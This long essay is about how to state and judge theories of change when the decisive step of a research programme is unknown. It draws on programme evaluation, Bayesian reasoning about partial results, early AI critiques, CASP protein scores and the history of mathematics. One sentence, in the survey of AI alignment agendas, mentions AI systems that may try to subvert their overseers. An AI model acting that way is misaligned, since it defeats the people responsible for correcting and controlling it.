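# Theories of change for speculative research: judging progress when the decisive step is unknown

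## What a theory of change is and what an unknown decisive step does to it

A theory of change is an explicit account of the steps by which people expect their present work to achieve a goal, and of the assumptions behind those steps. Charities, foundations and governments write theories of change for social programmes. In a job-training scheme, the chain runs from an activity (holding classes) through intermediate results (trainees learn a craft, employers hire them) to the outcome the sponsors want (steady work). Researchers also write them, for goals such as a cure for a disease or a safe way to build a powerful technology. Their chains are often missing the decisive step, because nobody can yet name the finding that would make the goal achievable. This makes the theory hard to write and even harder to check, since there is no agreed list of things that should have happened by now.

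### Where the idea came from

The term "theory of change" comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. Evaluators often draw a logic model, a diagram linking what goes into a programme (teachers trained in childhood asthma) to what it produces (children who manage their asthma better) and then to the result people want (healthier children). Someone can fill in every box without explaining why one should lead to the next.

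Carol Weiss, an American evaluation scholar, thought those missing reasons deserved study in their own right. In the early 1990s Weiss was working with a group at the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, on how to evaluate neighbourhood anti-poverty initiatives. These initiatives dealt with schools, health care, housing and jobs all at once, and much of their design was worked out along the way. Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) advised evaluators to identify the "theories of change" behind an initiative in as much detail as possible, then gather data on each step. If the initiative failed, they would know which step had gone wrong. Some programme developers told Weiss that spelling out their assumptions was as valuable to them as the evaluation's results.

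About a decade later, Patricia Rogers found in *Theory-Based Evaluation* (2007) that evaluators were using programme theory widely but often simplistically.

### Backward from the goal, forward from the means

Planners can build the chain from either end. Andrea Anderson, in *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, a guide for people who run planning sessions, recommends starting from the goal. The group asks "What must occur before our outcome can be achieved?", writes down the answers as preconditions, and then asks the same question about each precondition, for three to five rounds. It keeps only preconditions that are necessary and that together suffice. In forward planning, the group instead asks "What can we do to bring the outcome about?", which comes more naturally to most people.

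Anderson's worked example adapts a real programme, Project Superwoman, which trained survivors of domestic violence for trades such as plumbing and carpentry. The goal is long-term employment at a livable wage. It has three immediate preconditions, which are that the women can cope with crises, have marketable skills, and behave as a workplace expects. These depend on counselling, trade classes and internships, and the chain continues down to regular child care and women hearing of the programme. The planners add activities, assumptions and indicators (the evidence that would show a precondition is met) only after mapping this chain. The goal is met if 90% of graduates stay in a job for at least six months and earn at least $12 an hour. One assumption is that employers in these trades have jobs open to women.

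Working backward and working forward each correct the other. Working backward, the founders saw that a trainee needs literacy, some arithmetic and a fairly stable life before she can benefit much from a trade class. They screened applicants for these because, when they worked forward from their resources, they saw that they could not provide them.

Every link in this programme is familiar, but that does not make it strong. Weiss breaks a similar scheme, job training for disadvantaged young people, into fifteen small steps, and many of them fail for some trainees, who drop out, learn skills that do not match the vacancies, or quit their jobs within weeks. By Weiss's account, the best such schemes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Policymakers hailed one in San Diego as a great success because about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had work after two years,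 though part of that gap later faded.

Still, evaluators of job training know where the chain of steps might fail. Evaluators can also measure an early result instead of the final one when research has established the link between them. Weiss points out that someone evaluating an anti-smoking programme can just count the people who quit, because medical researchers have already shown that quitting improves health.

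### A chain with its central link missing

Research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend, has few links of that quality. Agent foundations, one line of this research, tries to give concepts such as agency and optimisation a mathematical footing. Arb Research, which reviewed the whole of technical AI safety in 2025, describes the theory of change for this work in three stages. Researchers first work out rigorously what agents are and what it means for one to be aligned. From that they derive the conditions any aligned system must meet, and show which hopes cannot be fulfilled. Finally, they use the theory to design systems that stay safe even when reflecting on themselves. Anyone with the training can start on the first stage today, and the last is recognisably engineering, but no one can say which theorem would turn an understanding of agents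 into a design.

Anderson's backward procedure stops working here after a round or two, because competent researchers disagree about what must exist before anyone can build a safe and very capable system. Their answers include a theory of agents, tools for reading a neural network's internal computations, and a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. It is hard to show that any of these is necessary, and harder to show that a given list is sufficient. Arb Research lists three requirements for debate, a scheme that tries to get trustworthy work out of AI systems by having them argue against each other, and calls these requirements "necessary but probably not sufficient". Forward planning, by contrast, always gives people something to do but doesn't show whether it leads anywhere.

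The *decisive step* is the result without which nobody can reach the goal and after which the remaining work is comparatively routine. A *route* is one candidate approach, which may not work. The *solution path* is the sequence of results on which the solution depends, and *off-path work* is research aimed at the goal whose results the solution doesn't use. Both can be identified only in hindsight. Off-path work is not necessarily wasted, since it may still train people and build up a field. Some goals have no decisive step because the difficulty is spread over many moderate results, and ordinary project planning handles those goals tolerably well.

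Two further terms describe how researchers choose their work, regardless of the results. *Targeted work* is research that someone picks by reasoning back from the goal to a problem that must be solved. For example, researchers looking for "heuristic explanations" of neural networks want warning of rare, extreme behaviour. This led them to the precise problem of predicting the spread of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running it on many sample inputs would, with a certificate to prove it. *Exploratory work* is research that someone picks out of curiosity or because it looks promising, without a fixed account of its use. For example, some researchers collect strange behaviours in language models. Arb Research compares this with the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, which taught scientists a good deal about the healthy mind.

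Either kind of research can turn out to be on the path to a solution or off it. A researcher who reasons backward from the goal can make no errors in reasoning and still end up off the path because their picture of the goal was mistaken. Some people take a middle course and tie open-ended research to proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. Alignment researchers disagree about how far to trust such tasks.

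### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody knows how to solve this" can mean three things. People may not know which route works. They may not know how hard the problem is, so even on the right route they cannot tell whether they need two years or fifty. Or they may not know whether the problem can be solved at all. If it cannot, the best available result is a proof of that. The impossibility results that agent-foundations researchers look for bear on this last question.

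The same disappointing year means different things depending on which of the three someone has in mind. In an invented example, a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that a problem is solvable and that, if it is, exactly one of three equally plausible routes, A, B and C, will work. Each route then has about a 27% chance of being the right one, and there is a 20% chance that none is. If a team proves that A does not work, the chances for B and C rise to 36% each, and the chance that the problem has no solution also rises, to 27%.

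Suppose instead that the team on A merely fails to find a solution in a year, and that a year's work on the right route would succeed only half the time. The probability that A is the right route falls to about 15%. B and C rise only to 31% each, and "no solution" to 23%. The team has learned much less, because A may be the right route but need more than a year's work. A funder who treats slow progress on A as a refutation of A has confused not knowing how hard the problem is with not knowing which route is right.

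Disagreements over strategy often come from the second kind. *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists the difficulty of alignment among the field's "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which interventions make sense. People who make different assumptions about that difficulty adopt different theories of action, even when they share a goal.

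### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a theory of change has five steps, all of them necessary, and its author gives each a 60% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078,

or about 8%. Every step looks better than even, and the plan as a whole is a long shot. For even odds overall, each step would need a chance of about 87%. Making one step certain lifts the total only to 13%.

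This sum is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it leans on an assumption that is often false. The chance of the whole chain is really

P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × …

where each term is the chance of a step *given that all the earlier ones have succeeded*. Early success is usually a sign that the problem is tractable and the team is good, so the later terms ought to be higher than they look from the starting line. Imagine that the problem is either easy or hard, with equal odds, and that each step has a 90% chance if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Seen alone, each step still has a 60% chance. But the chance of all five is now the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is about 30%, nearly four times the first answer. Uncertainty about difficulty is a common cause of just this sort, so the simple product will tend to be too gloomy about speculative research. Dependence can also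 pull the other way, as when a team spends most of its money on step one and starves step five.

The other doubtful assumption is that there is only one chain. In Weiss's example of a counselling programme, the counsellor may help a young woman by giving her insight into her situation, serving as a role model, telling her about jobs or referring her to other help, and any of these might be enough. Weiss advised evaluators to follow several chains at once and to drop one only when the evidence showed that its effects had petered out. If three independent chains each have an 8% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 22%. But chains that look separate often share a link. If all of them depend on AI companies adopting the result, and the chance of that is 60%, adding more chains cannot raise the total chance above 60%.

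The product of the probabilities can also be too high, because authors leave out steps they have not thought of. It also depends on how finely they divide the programme. Weiss's fifteen steps at 90% each multiply to 21%, but grouping them into five steps at 90% each would give 59%. When the decisive step is unknown, one of the figures reflects a hope that some result, of a kind nobody can yet describe, will turn up, rather than the chance of a particular event. Two people who disagree about the product probably disagree about that figure, so it is worth listing separately.

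### How alignment and governance researchers state theirs

Arb Research's 2025 review shows current practice in alignment. For each research agenda, it typically gives a short description, a theory of change, the general approach (such as engineering or mathematics) and a "target case", which is average, pessimistic or worst-case. The target case indicates how bad a situation the agenda is supposed to handle, which makes an assumption about difficulty explicit. The review assigns "average" to supervising a model by reading its written reasoning, and "worst-case" to control, the attempt to get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers.

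Much of this falls short of Anderson's standard. The format has no regular place for an indicator, a threshold or a date, though an occasional entry includes a goalpost. Many of the theories of change start with a technique and work forward to a benefit. The entry for iterative alignment, the work of adjusting a model's outputs after its main training, is a list of assumptions, including that the capabilities that matter are harder to achieve than alignment. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on this full-time, so a lot of effort depends on those assumptions. Listing them at least helps critics see what to challenge.

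Arb Research says that its reviewers are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent about two hours on each. It also says that they tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but mostly failed. That is a serious gap for this report, because the decisive step is likely to be least clear in such work.

Researchers in AI governance have done more to name the parts of a theory of change than to fill them in. Maas's companion review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), collects terms for the connection between immediate proposals and eventual goals. It also suggests a new one, a "strategic approach", consisting of shared assumptions about the problem, a picture of what solving it would look like, a view of history to draw analogies from, and a set of intermediate goals. Some of the models Maas reviews start with present work and reason forward to its effects. In Allan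 Dafoe's, research creates assets, such as worked-out ideas, that can later inform important decisions. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* starts with the goal. It describes stable, safe outcomes and urges people in the field to state which one they are working towards. One such outcome is a world in which defensive uses of AI permanently outpace offensive ones. The proposed way to reach it is to develop the defensive technologies first, but it is uncertain whether anyone can tell in advance which technologies those are.

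## When a partial result is evidence that the goal is closer

When the decisive step is still unknown, people judge a theory of change by *partial results*, which are findings short of the goal that someone offers as progress towards it. Some partial results are good evidence that the goal is closer, and some are nearly worthless. Experts have confused the two before, as in the well-documented case of early machine translation.

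### The first-step fallacy

In June 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world spending more than half their working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about three million dollars a year. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) attributed the enthusiasm to early progress. Researchers had quickly solved many problems, and their programs produced rough translations that an expert reader could make sense of. Many of them came to feel that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, because the problems they had solved were the simplest ones and the "few" that remained were very hard.

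In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reviewed work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found the same pattern in most of these areas of artificial intelligence, a dramatic early success followed by unexpected trouble. One program had beaten a former Connecticut checkers champion, but a much-publicised chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. That same year, the builder of a program that proved theorems in school geometry wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but none did in that time.

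Two AI researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, a man who climbs a tree has made progress towards reaching the moon. Each branch brings him closer to the moon, but he has no reason to think that more climbing will get him there.

Dreyfus later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his definition: the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI from the start, so any improvement to a program, however trivial, is a step forward. Someone who makes this mistake knows that the work has advanced and that the goal lies further on, but assumes, without saying so, that the remaining work is of the same kind.

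This point is logically sound, but it can't settle any real case, because the dispute is over whether something of a different kind lies in between. The tree-climber looks foolish because we already know what it takes to reach the moon. Dreyfus partly conceded this by asking whether AI researchers faced a gap, like the climber, or a continuum on which each gain takes more effort than the last, as when a body approaches the speed of light. A slowdown would look much the same in both cases.

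Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote the fiercest and probably the best early reply to Hubert Dreyfus's claim that AI was stagnating. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert asked how anyone could measure the alleged stagnation and how much progress would refute the claim. He compared AI with aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while by the 1960s the people solving the problems of supersonic flight could do neither. An outsider who judges a field only by its finished machines will think it has stalled just when it has matured enough to have specialised problems.

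Papert also found two errors of inference in Dreyfus's argument. Dreyfus concluded from the failure of one algorithm that the problem had no solution, and he drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

### What later progress in AI showed

Dreyfus is reputed to have said that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, traced the story to his remark about a single game in 1960 and found that he never made the general claim. He did lose to a chess program in 1967. He had argued that chess is "uncomputable" in practice, and Martin and Williams reconstruct his argument as ruling out three ways a machine could play well. It could search every line of play, but there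 are far too many. It could use a mathematical shortcut, like the one that guarantees a win at the matchstick game nim, but chess has none. Or programmers could write down the rules of thumb masters use to ignore bad moves, but Dreyfus thought that a master's skill doesn't consist of rules and so nobody could write it down.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, used something missing from this list. It stored 700,000 past grandmaster games and gave extra credit to moves that had served strong players well in the same position, so it drew on their skill without anyone having to put that skill into words. Martin and Williams perhaps make too much of this library, since Deep Blue also searched on an enormous scale, as one would expect from Papert's remark about capacity. But the elimination failed whether the library or the search mattered more.

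Translation took longer. Bar-Hillel thought he could almost prove that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, even in the long run. His example was "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. Translating "pen" requires knowing that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. His verdict held up for a long time. Macklovitch (1996) could still defend it at a 1995 symposium, in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* (1998), Dreyfus accepted that people could in principle converse with computers in ordinary language, but saw good reasons to doubt that the techniques of the day would ever achieve it. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he wrote that there was no reason to think anyone was making progress towards AI at all.

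Dreyfus's 1965 report said that significant advances in the harder areas of artificial intelligence would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort". That was badly wrong. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, judged that the performance of large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, had called his critique into question, at least as far as behaviour goes. By 2026 there is little doubt about the behaviour. Digital computers translate, recognise faces and handwriting, hold open-ended conversations and prove important new theorems.

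They don't work the way the programs of the 1950s did, though. Hand-built dictionaries and written rules of thumb mostly could not be extended to reach the goal, as Dreyfus said. But he was wrong to conclude from their failure that no route existed. That conclusion requires a complete list of routes, which nobody has while the decisive step is unknown. The optimists did not do very well either. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and he was mostly wrong about the methods that would achieve it.

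### A test for partial results

A result supports a route only to the extent that the result was more likely if the route works than if it doesn't. Both sides spent a lot of effort on whether the early successes were "real" progress, but it is more useful to ask how likely each success would have been if the route did not work.

Suppose a route has a 10% chance of working, and a team on that route gets a result that would turn up 90% of the time if the route works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 routes like this one, 100 would work, and 90 of those would produce the result. The other 900 wouldn't work, but 540 of them would also produce it. So 90 of the 630 routes with the result would work, which means the result raises the chance that the team's route works from 10% to about 14%.

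Now change one number. Suppose that only 5% of the routes that don't work would produce the result. That makes 45 misleading successes instead of 540, and the chance becomes 90 out of 135, or 67%. In symbols, with W for "the route works" and R for the result,

P(W | R) = P(R | W) × P(W) / [P(R | W) × P(W) + P(R | not W) × P(not W)].

The conclusion here depended entirely on P(R | not W), which people seldom state. Teams tend to say what they would expect to see if they are right. To estimate P(R | not W), they have to look at routes that failed and check how often those produced equally impressive results. For AI in 1965, the answer was "quite often", and Dreyfus's survey is a valuable record of this even though his conclusion was wrong. The same question applies to current work. Sparse autoencoders split a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can label. Those labels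 are evidence of progress on safety only if a method that was no use for safety would seldom have produced them.

A long list of successes may be weaker evidence than it seems. In the first example, the result was one and a half times as likely on a working route as on a failing one. Ten independent results of that strength would raise the probability that the route works from 10% to about 87%. But if all ten came easily for the same reason, such as all involving short, simple sentences, they are worth little more than one. Bar-Hillel diagnosed much the same illusion in researchers who counted the problems they had solved, all of which were easy.

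Selective reporting similarly weakens the evidence. Suppose a team ran twenty independent experiments, each with a 5% chance of producing the impressive result on a failing route, and reported only the best. The chance of at least one success on a failing route is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even if a working route were certain to produce a success, the team's result would raise the probability that the route works from 10% to only about 15%. A reader who doesn't know about the other nineteen experiments would raise it to 67%.

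These numbers are hard to estimate, and sensible people can disagree about all of them, but it helps to find out which one they disagree about. If a critic and an enthusiast both put P(R | not W) at 60%, they ought to agree that the result changed little, however far apart they started. The meaning of "works" also matters. Bar-Hillel thought the translation programs of his day were close to being commercially useful if a human editor corrected their output, so their rough translations were decent evidence for that more modest goal, even though they were weak evidence for full automation.

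### Judging a whole programme

Researchers rarely give up a line of work because of one result; they adjust something and carry on. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos therefore proposed judging a series of theories over time. A research programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

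By the 1830s astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to its calculated position. In the Bayesian test, P(R | not W) was tiny, because a false theory would be very unlikely to predict the planet's position so closely. When someone instead adjusts a theory to fit data they have already seen, it will fit whether or not the programme is any good, so the fit is almost no evidence for the programme.

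Dreyfus had made the same kind of complaint five years before Lakatos's essay. Allen Newell and Simon had built a program, the General Problem Solver, to solve logic problems as people do, and compared its steps with a human subject's. At one point the subject went back and corrected an earlier move, and nothing in the program corresponded to this. Newell and Simon suggested giving the program "a little continuous hindsight". Dreyfus compared this to ancient astronomers adding epicycles, extra circles in a planet's path, to save a theory that no longer fitted.

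Lakatos's distinction gives no rule for when to abandon a programme, an objection Paul Feyerabend pressed in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970). A degenerating programme may recover, and if it is reasonable to wait a year for that, it is hard to see why it would be unreasonable to wait another. The ideas that the Earth moves and that matter consists of atoms were both out of favour for centuries before scientists accepted them. Without a time limit the standard forbids nothing, and any particular limit is arbitrary. Astronomers faced this problem with Mercury, whose orbit, like that of Uranus, departed from Newton's theory. They again proposed an unseen planet and searched for it for decades, but it did not exist. They could not have known from the proposal itself that this case would turn out differently.

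In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), Lakatos argued that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme so long as they admit its poor record, but that journals may decline the papers and foundations may decline to pay. I think this is of some use to funders, although it sounds like an evasion and Feyerabend treated it as one. A foundation with money for only three programmes can turn down a fourth without calling anyone irrational.

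Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), dealt with the difficulty by separating two decisions that Lakatos had treated as one. He recommends *accepting*, or treating as if it were true, the body of theory that has solved the most important problems and left the fewest difficulties. He recommends *pursuing*, or working on, whichever is currently making progress fastest, even if it has solved few problems so far. Galileo's physics at first had much less to show than Aristotle's, but on Laudan's account people could reasonably work on it well before they had reason to accept it.

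His rule for pursuit favors new approaches that have just solved the easiest problems, because they show a very high rate of progress. Machine translation would have easily met this standard in the mid-1950s. That is not so bad for a rule about what to pursue, since it was sensible for some people to work on machine translation in 1955, though it was a mistake to promise that it would succeed.

Philosophers now discuss the second decision as a question of *pursuit-worthiness*, meaning whether an idea deserves further work, as distinct from whether anyone should believe it. Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber's *Rationality and Irrationality in the History of Continental Drift* (2012) applies this to Alfred Wegener, who proposed early in the twentieth century that the continents move. Wegener could explain why rocks and fossils match on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but he had no convincing account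 of what could move a continent. The paper argues that it was irrational to dismiss his theory as unworthy of pursuit, which is a much weaker claim than that geologists should have believed it. Rune Nyrup's *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit* (2015) argues that we have reason to investigate a hypothesis if it would explain a great deal if true, and that people often mistake this for a reason to believe it. Jamie Shaw's *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022) takes Feyerabend's side and questions whether there can be even minimal criteria for what deserves pursuit.

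The 14% and 67% in the worked example are estimates of how likely the route is to succeed. A route with a 14% chance may well deserve a team if the work is cheap or the goal is very valuable. A partial result can also affect whether a route is worth pursuing while hardly changing its probability of success, for example by giving researchers a quick way to find out whether the route is hopeless.

### A measure that did track the goal

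Work on protein structure had a score that meant the same thing to everybody, which early AI lacked. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for half a century biologists tried to compute the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or are still working on, and have not yet published. Teams typically have three weeks to send back their predictions, which independent assessors then compare with the experimental structures.

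The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of the chain's central carbon atoms that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions, then within 2, 4 and 8. The score is the average of the four percentages. A model with 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% of its atoms within those limits, respectively, scores 77.

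Scores in protein structure prediction were discouraging for a long time. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy rose slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, mostly on moderately difficult proteins, while the hard ones, which had no known relative whose structure could serve as a template, remained intractable. *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions* puts the score at about 35 in 2006. In 2018 the first version of AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, averaged 61.4 on targets without templates (Senior, 2019). In 2020 AlphaFold2 raised the median for the best models above 90, which for many proteins is about as close as experiments can get. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors that year, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

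Before AlphaFold, the contest had already shown researchers where the difficulty was, because methods that relied on templates were doing well and the rest were not. It also gave some warning of the coming advance, through predictions of which amino acids touch in the folded protein. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so researchers can guess which pairs are in contact by comparing the sequences of related proteins. They had been trying this for about twenty-five years, and for many of those years only about a fifth of their predicted contacts were right. Precision was 21% in the 2012 round and 70% in 2018. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, credit the 2018 gains in overall accuracy to neural networks that predicted distances between amino acids, an extension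 of the same idea.

This was strong evidence by the Bayesian test, because teams could not have chosen easy targets or tuned their methods to the answers, and a set of correct contacts greatly narrows the possible shapes. It also supports Feyerabend's argument, since a funder who gave contact prediction fifteen years to prove itself would have cut it off before it succeeded.

No one could have predicted from the scores when the problem would be solved, or how. A straight line from 35 in 2006 through 61 in 2018 reaches 90 in about 2031, eleven years after it actually happened. The line is rough, since the figures don't all cover the same kinds of target, and *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* warns that comparing rounds is difficult in any case because the proteins are different each time. The winning design of 2018 didn't show what the solution would look like either, because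 DeepMind replaced it with an entirely different one for 2020, though the method still used evolutionary comparisons between related proteins.

CASP's score worked as well as it did largely because it measured the goal itself, on new examples whose answers the predictors did not have. Translation researchers had no comparable test. Bar-Hillel warned that a program whose output read smoothly and was "95%" correct could be worse than a clumsy one, because the reader could not spot the other 5%.

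Results for single proteins have barely moved since 2022 because most have almost no room left to improve, given the uncertainty in the experiments, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. A newcomer might misread this as the field stalling again. The breakthrough's implications for neighbouring problems were harder to predict. The same methods brought a huge improvement for complexes of several proteins in 2022. Many people hoped for a repeat with RNA, a different kind of chain molecule that also folds, but in 2024 deep learning methods were still no better there than traditional ones, and both did very badly without a template. The organisers think the most likely reason is that the methods have far fewer known RNA structures to learn from.

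## What research contributes when it misses the solution

Most research on a hard problem turns out not to lead to the solution, but it may still have been worth doing. It can rule out an approach, produce tools and concepts that other people need, show where the difficulty lies, train researchers, or make a disreputable problem respectable. All of these have happened, but they are also easy to claim for any failed project.

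### Ruling out a route

In early 1944 physicists at Los Alamos were designing a plutonium bomb that worked like a gun, firing one piece of metal into another. Emilio Segrè's group then found that plutonium from reactors splits on its own far too often, so the bomb would fizzle before the two pieces came together. The laboratory gave up the design in July and put most of its effort into implosion, which uses explosives to crush the plutonium. It tested an implosion bomb successfully a year later.

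Suppose a funder gives each of three rival routes, A, B and C, a 30% chance of being the one that works, and leaves 10% for the possibility that none does. If someone shows that A is hopeless, the funder rescales the remaining 70% to 100%. B and C each rise to 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%, and "none" rises to about 14%. The team on A has found nothing that will appear in the solution, but everyone else now has a better idea of where to look.

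A failure helps others only if they hear about it. A second funder that knows A failed and backs B has a 43% chance of picking the right route. A funder that doesn't know and picks among the three routes at random has about a 29% chance, because one time in three it funds A again. Researchers gain little by writing up a dead end, and a company may be happy to let its competitors find out for themselves. Leaving the failure unpublished can even attract people to A, since a route with no publications looks neglected.

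What the team writes also matters, because slow progress on A is much weaker evidence against it than a disproof. Segrè's measurement settled the question because it showed other physicists why the gun design would fail.

Proof that an approach cannot work is rarer than repeated failure, so people often rely on the failures. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls that people long "knew" that a ruler and compass could not trisect every angle, though they had no proof or even a notion of what one would look like. He was more tentative about matrix multiplication. After OpenAI showed in October 2026 how to multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, he would have taken a month or so without improvement as a hint that 2.25 was the limit. In November OpenAI proved that it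 was, for arithmetic circuits. Anyone still hoping to reach n² in that setting can now stop, because the proof rules it out in a way that no number of months without improvement could.

### Kummer's ideal numbers

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book in about 1637. To prove it, one only has to deal with n = 4 and with every odd prime p. In March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had a proof. He began by splitting the left-hand side into p factors,

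xᵖ + yᵖ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζᵖ⁻¹y),

where ζ is a complex number, other than 1, whose p-th power is 1. When ordinary whole numbers with no common factor multiply to give a p-th power, each of them must be a p-th power itself. Lamé applied the same rule to these factors, and the theorem seemed to follow.

The rule works for ordinary numbers because they break down into primes in only one way. Joseph Liouville asked at the same meeting whether that was also true of numbers built from ζ. Ernst Kummer had already shown, in 1844, that it sometimes isn't, and p = 23 is the first case where it fails. A simpler example uses numbers of the form a + b√−5. Here

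6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of the four factors breaks down any further. Kummer's remedy was to introduce extra "ideal" factors that are not themselves numbers of the given kind. In this example 2 becomes P × P, 3 becomes Q × R, and the other two factors become P × Q and P × R. Both ways of writing 6 now come to P × P × Q × R.

Kummer used ideal numbers to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for every "regular" prime exponent, which covers all the odd primes below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Other mathematicians refined the approach for more than a century, and by 1993 they had used computers to confirm the theorem for all exponents up to four million, but they never got a general proof this way.

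Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, with Richard Taylor's help on the last gap. The proof assumes that Fermat's equation has a solution and uses it to construct an elliptic curve, which is defined by a certain kind of cubic equation. Kenneth Ribet had shown that this curve would contradict a conjecture of Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura, and Wiles proved enough of the conjecture to rule the curve out. The argument does not factor xᵖ + yᵖ. It also doesn't use the cases that Kummer and his successors had settled, except for the smallest exponents.

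Kummer's approach did not lead to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it produced a concept that later mathematicians built on. In 1871 Richard Dedekind recast Kummer's ideal numbers as "ideals", which are sets of ordinary numbers. Ideals are now part of the basic language of algebra, including the language Wiles used. Several studies of past breakthroughs try to count such contributions, and anyone who does this has to decide whether to include one as indirect as Kummer's.

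Kummer's invention of ideal numbers is weaker evidence for the value of research that misses the solution than it first appears. He was mainly working on reciprocity laws, which concern the remainders that perfect powers leave on division, and he regarded Fermat's Last Theorem as something of a curiosity. Mathematicians would probably have developed ideal numbers even without Fermat's problem.

### Finding where the difficulty lies

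A failed approach can show what a successful one would have to do differently. Computer scientists have learned a lot this way about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most expect the answer to be no, and in the 1980s many hoped to prove it by showing that small circuits cannot solve certain problems.

In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that nearly all the then known proofs that a problem requires large circuits had a common form. An argument of that form strong enough to separate P from NP would also yield a fast way to break codes that most cryptographers believe are secure, and breaking such codes is the sort of problem it was meant to prove hard. P versus NP is still open, so nobody can say whether this result will help lead to a solution, but anyone who proposes a proof now has to explain how it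 avoids this obstacle.

### People and respectability

Early machine translation failed to scale, for reasons Bar-Hillel diagnosed, but it left behind a profession. Researchers founded the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics in 1962. After a critical report in 1966, American agencies cut funding for machine translation, and in 1968 the association dropped "Machine Translation" from its name. Its journal and conferences later published much of the statistical and neural work that eventually made machine translation good.

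A failed project can also make a field more respectable to some people and less so to others. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew steam-powered model aircraft for more than half a mile in 1896 and then set out to build one that could carry a person. The Wright brothers did not use his design, but Wilbur Wright later wrote that the belief in human flight of the head of America's leading scientific institution had helped persuade them to start. Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew, and the newspapers jeered. The War Department, the most obvious customer for an airplane, had given Langley $50,000. His failure embarrassed it, and it turned the Wrights away when they approached it in 1905.

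### Shimi's productive mistakes

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Adam Shimi, is a general defence of unpromising research. It builds on Shimura's remark that his friend Taniyama made "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimi would not have bet on any alignment proposal then current, but he thought the field was making progress. In his view, a hard problem is rarely solved by one clearly adequate idea. People propose many partly right ideas, and later researchers keep a piece of each. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, at first predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's. According to Shimi, complexity theorists have made more progress by asking why their problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions.

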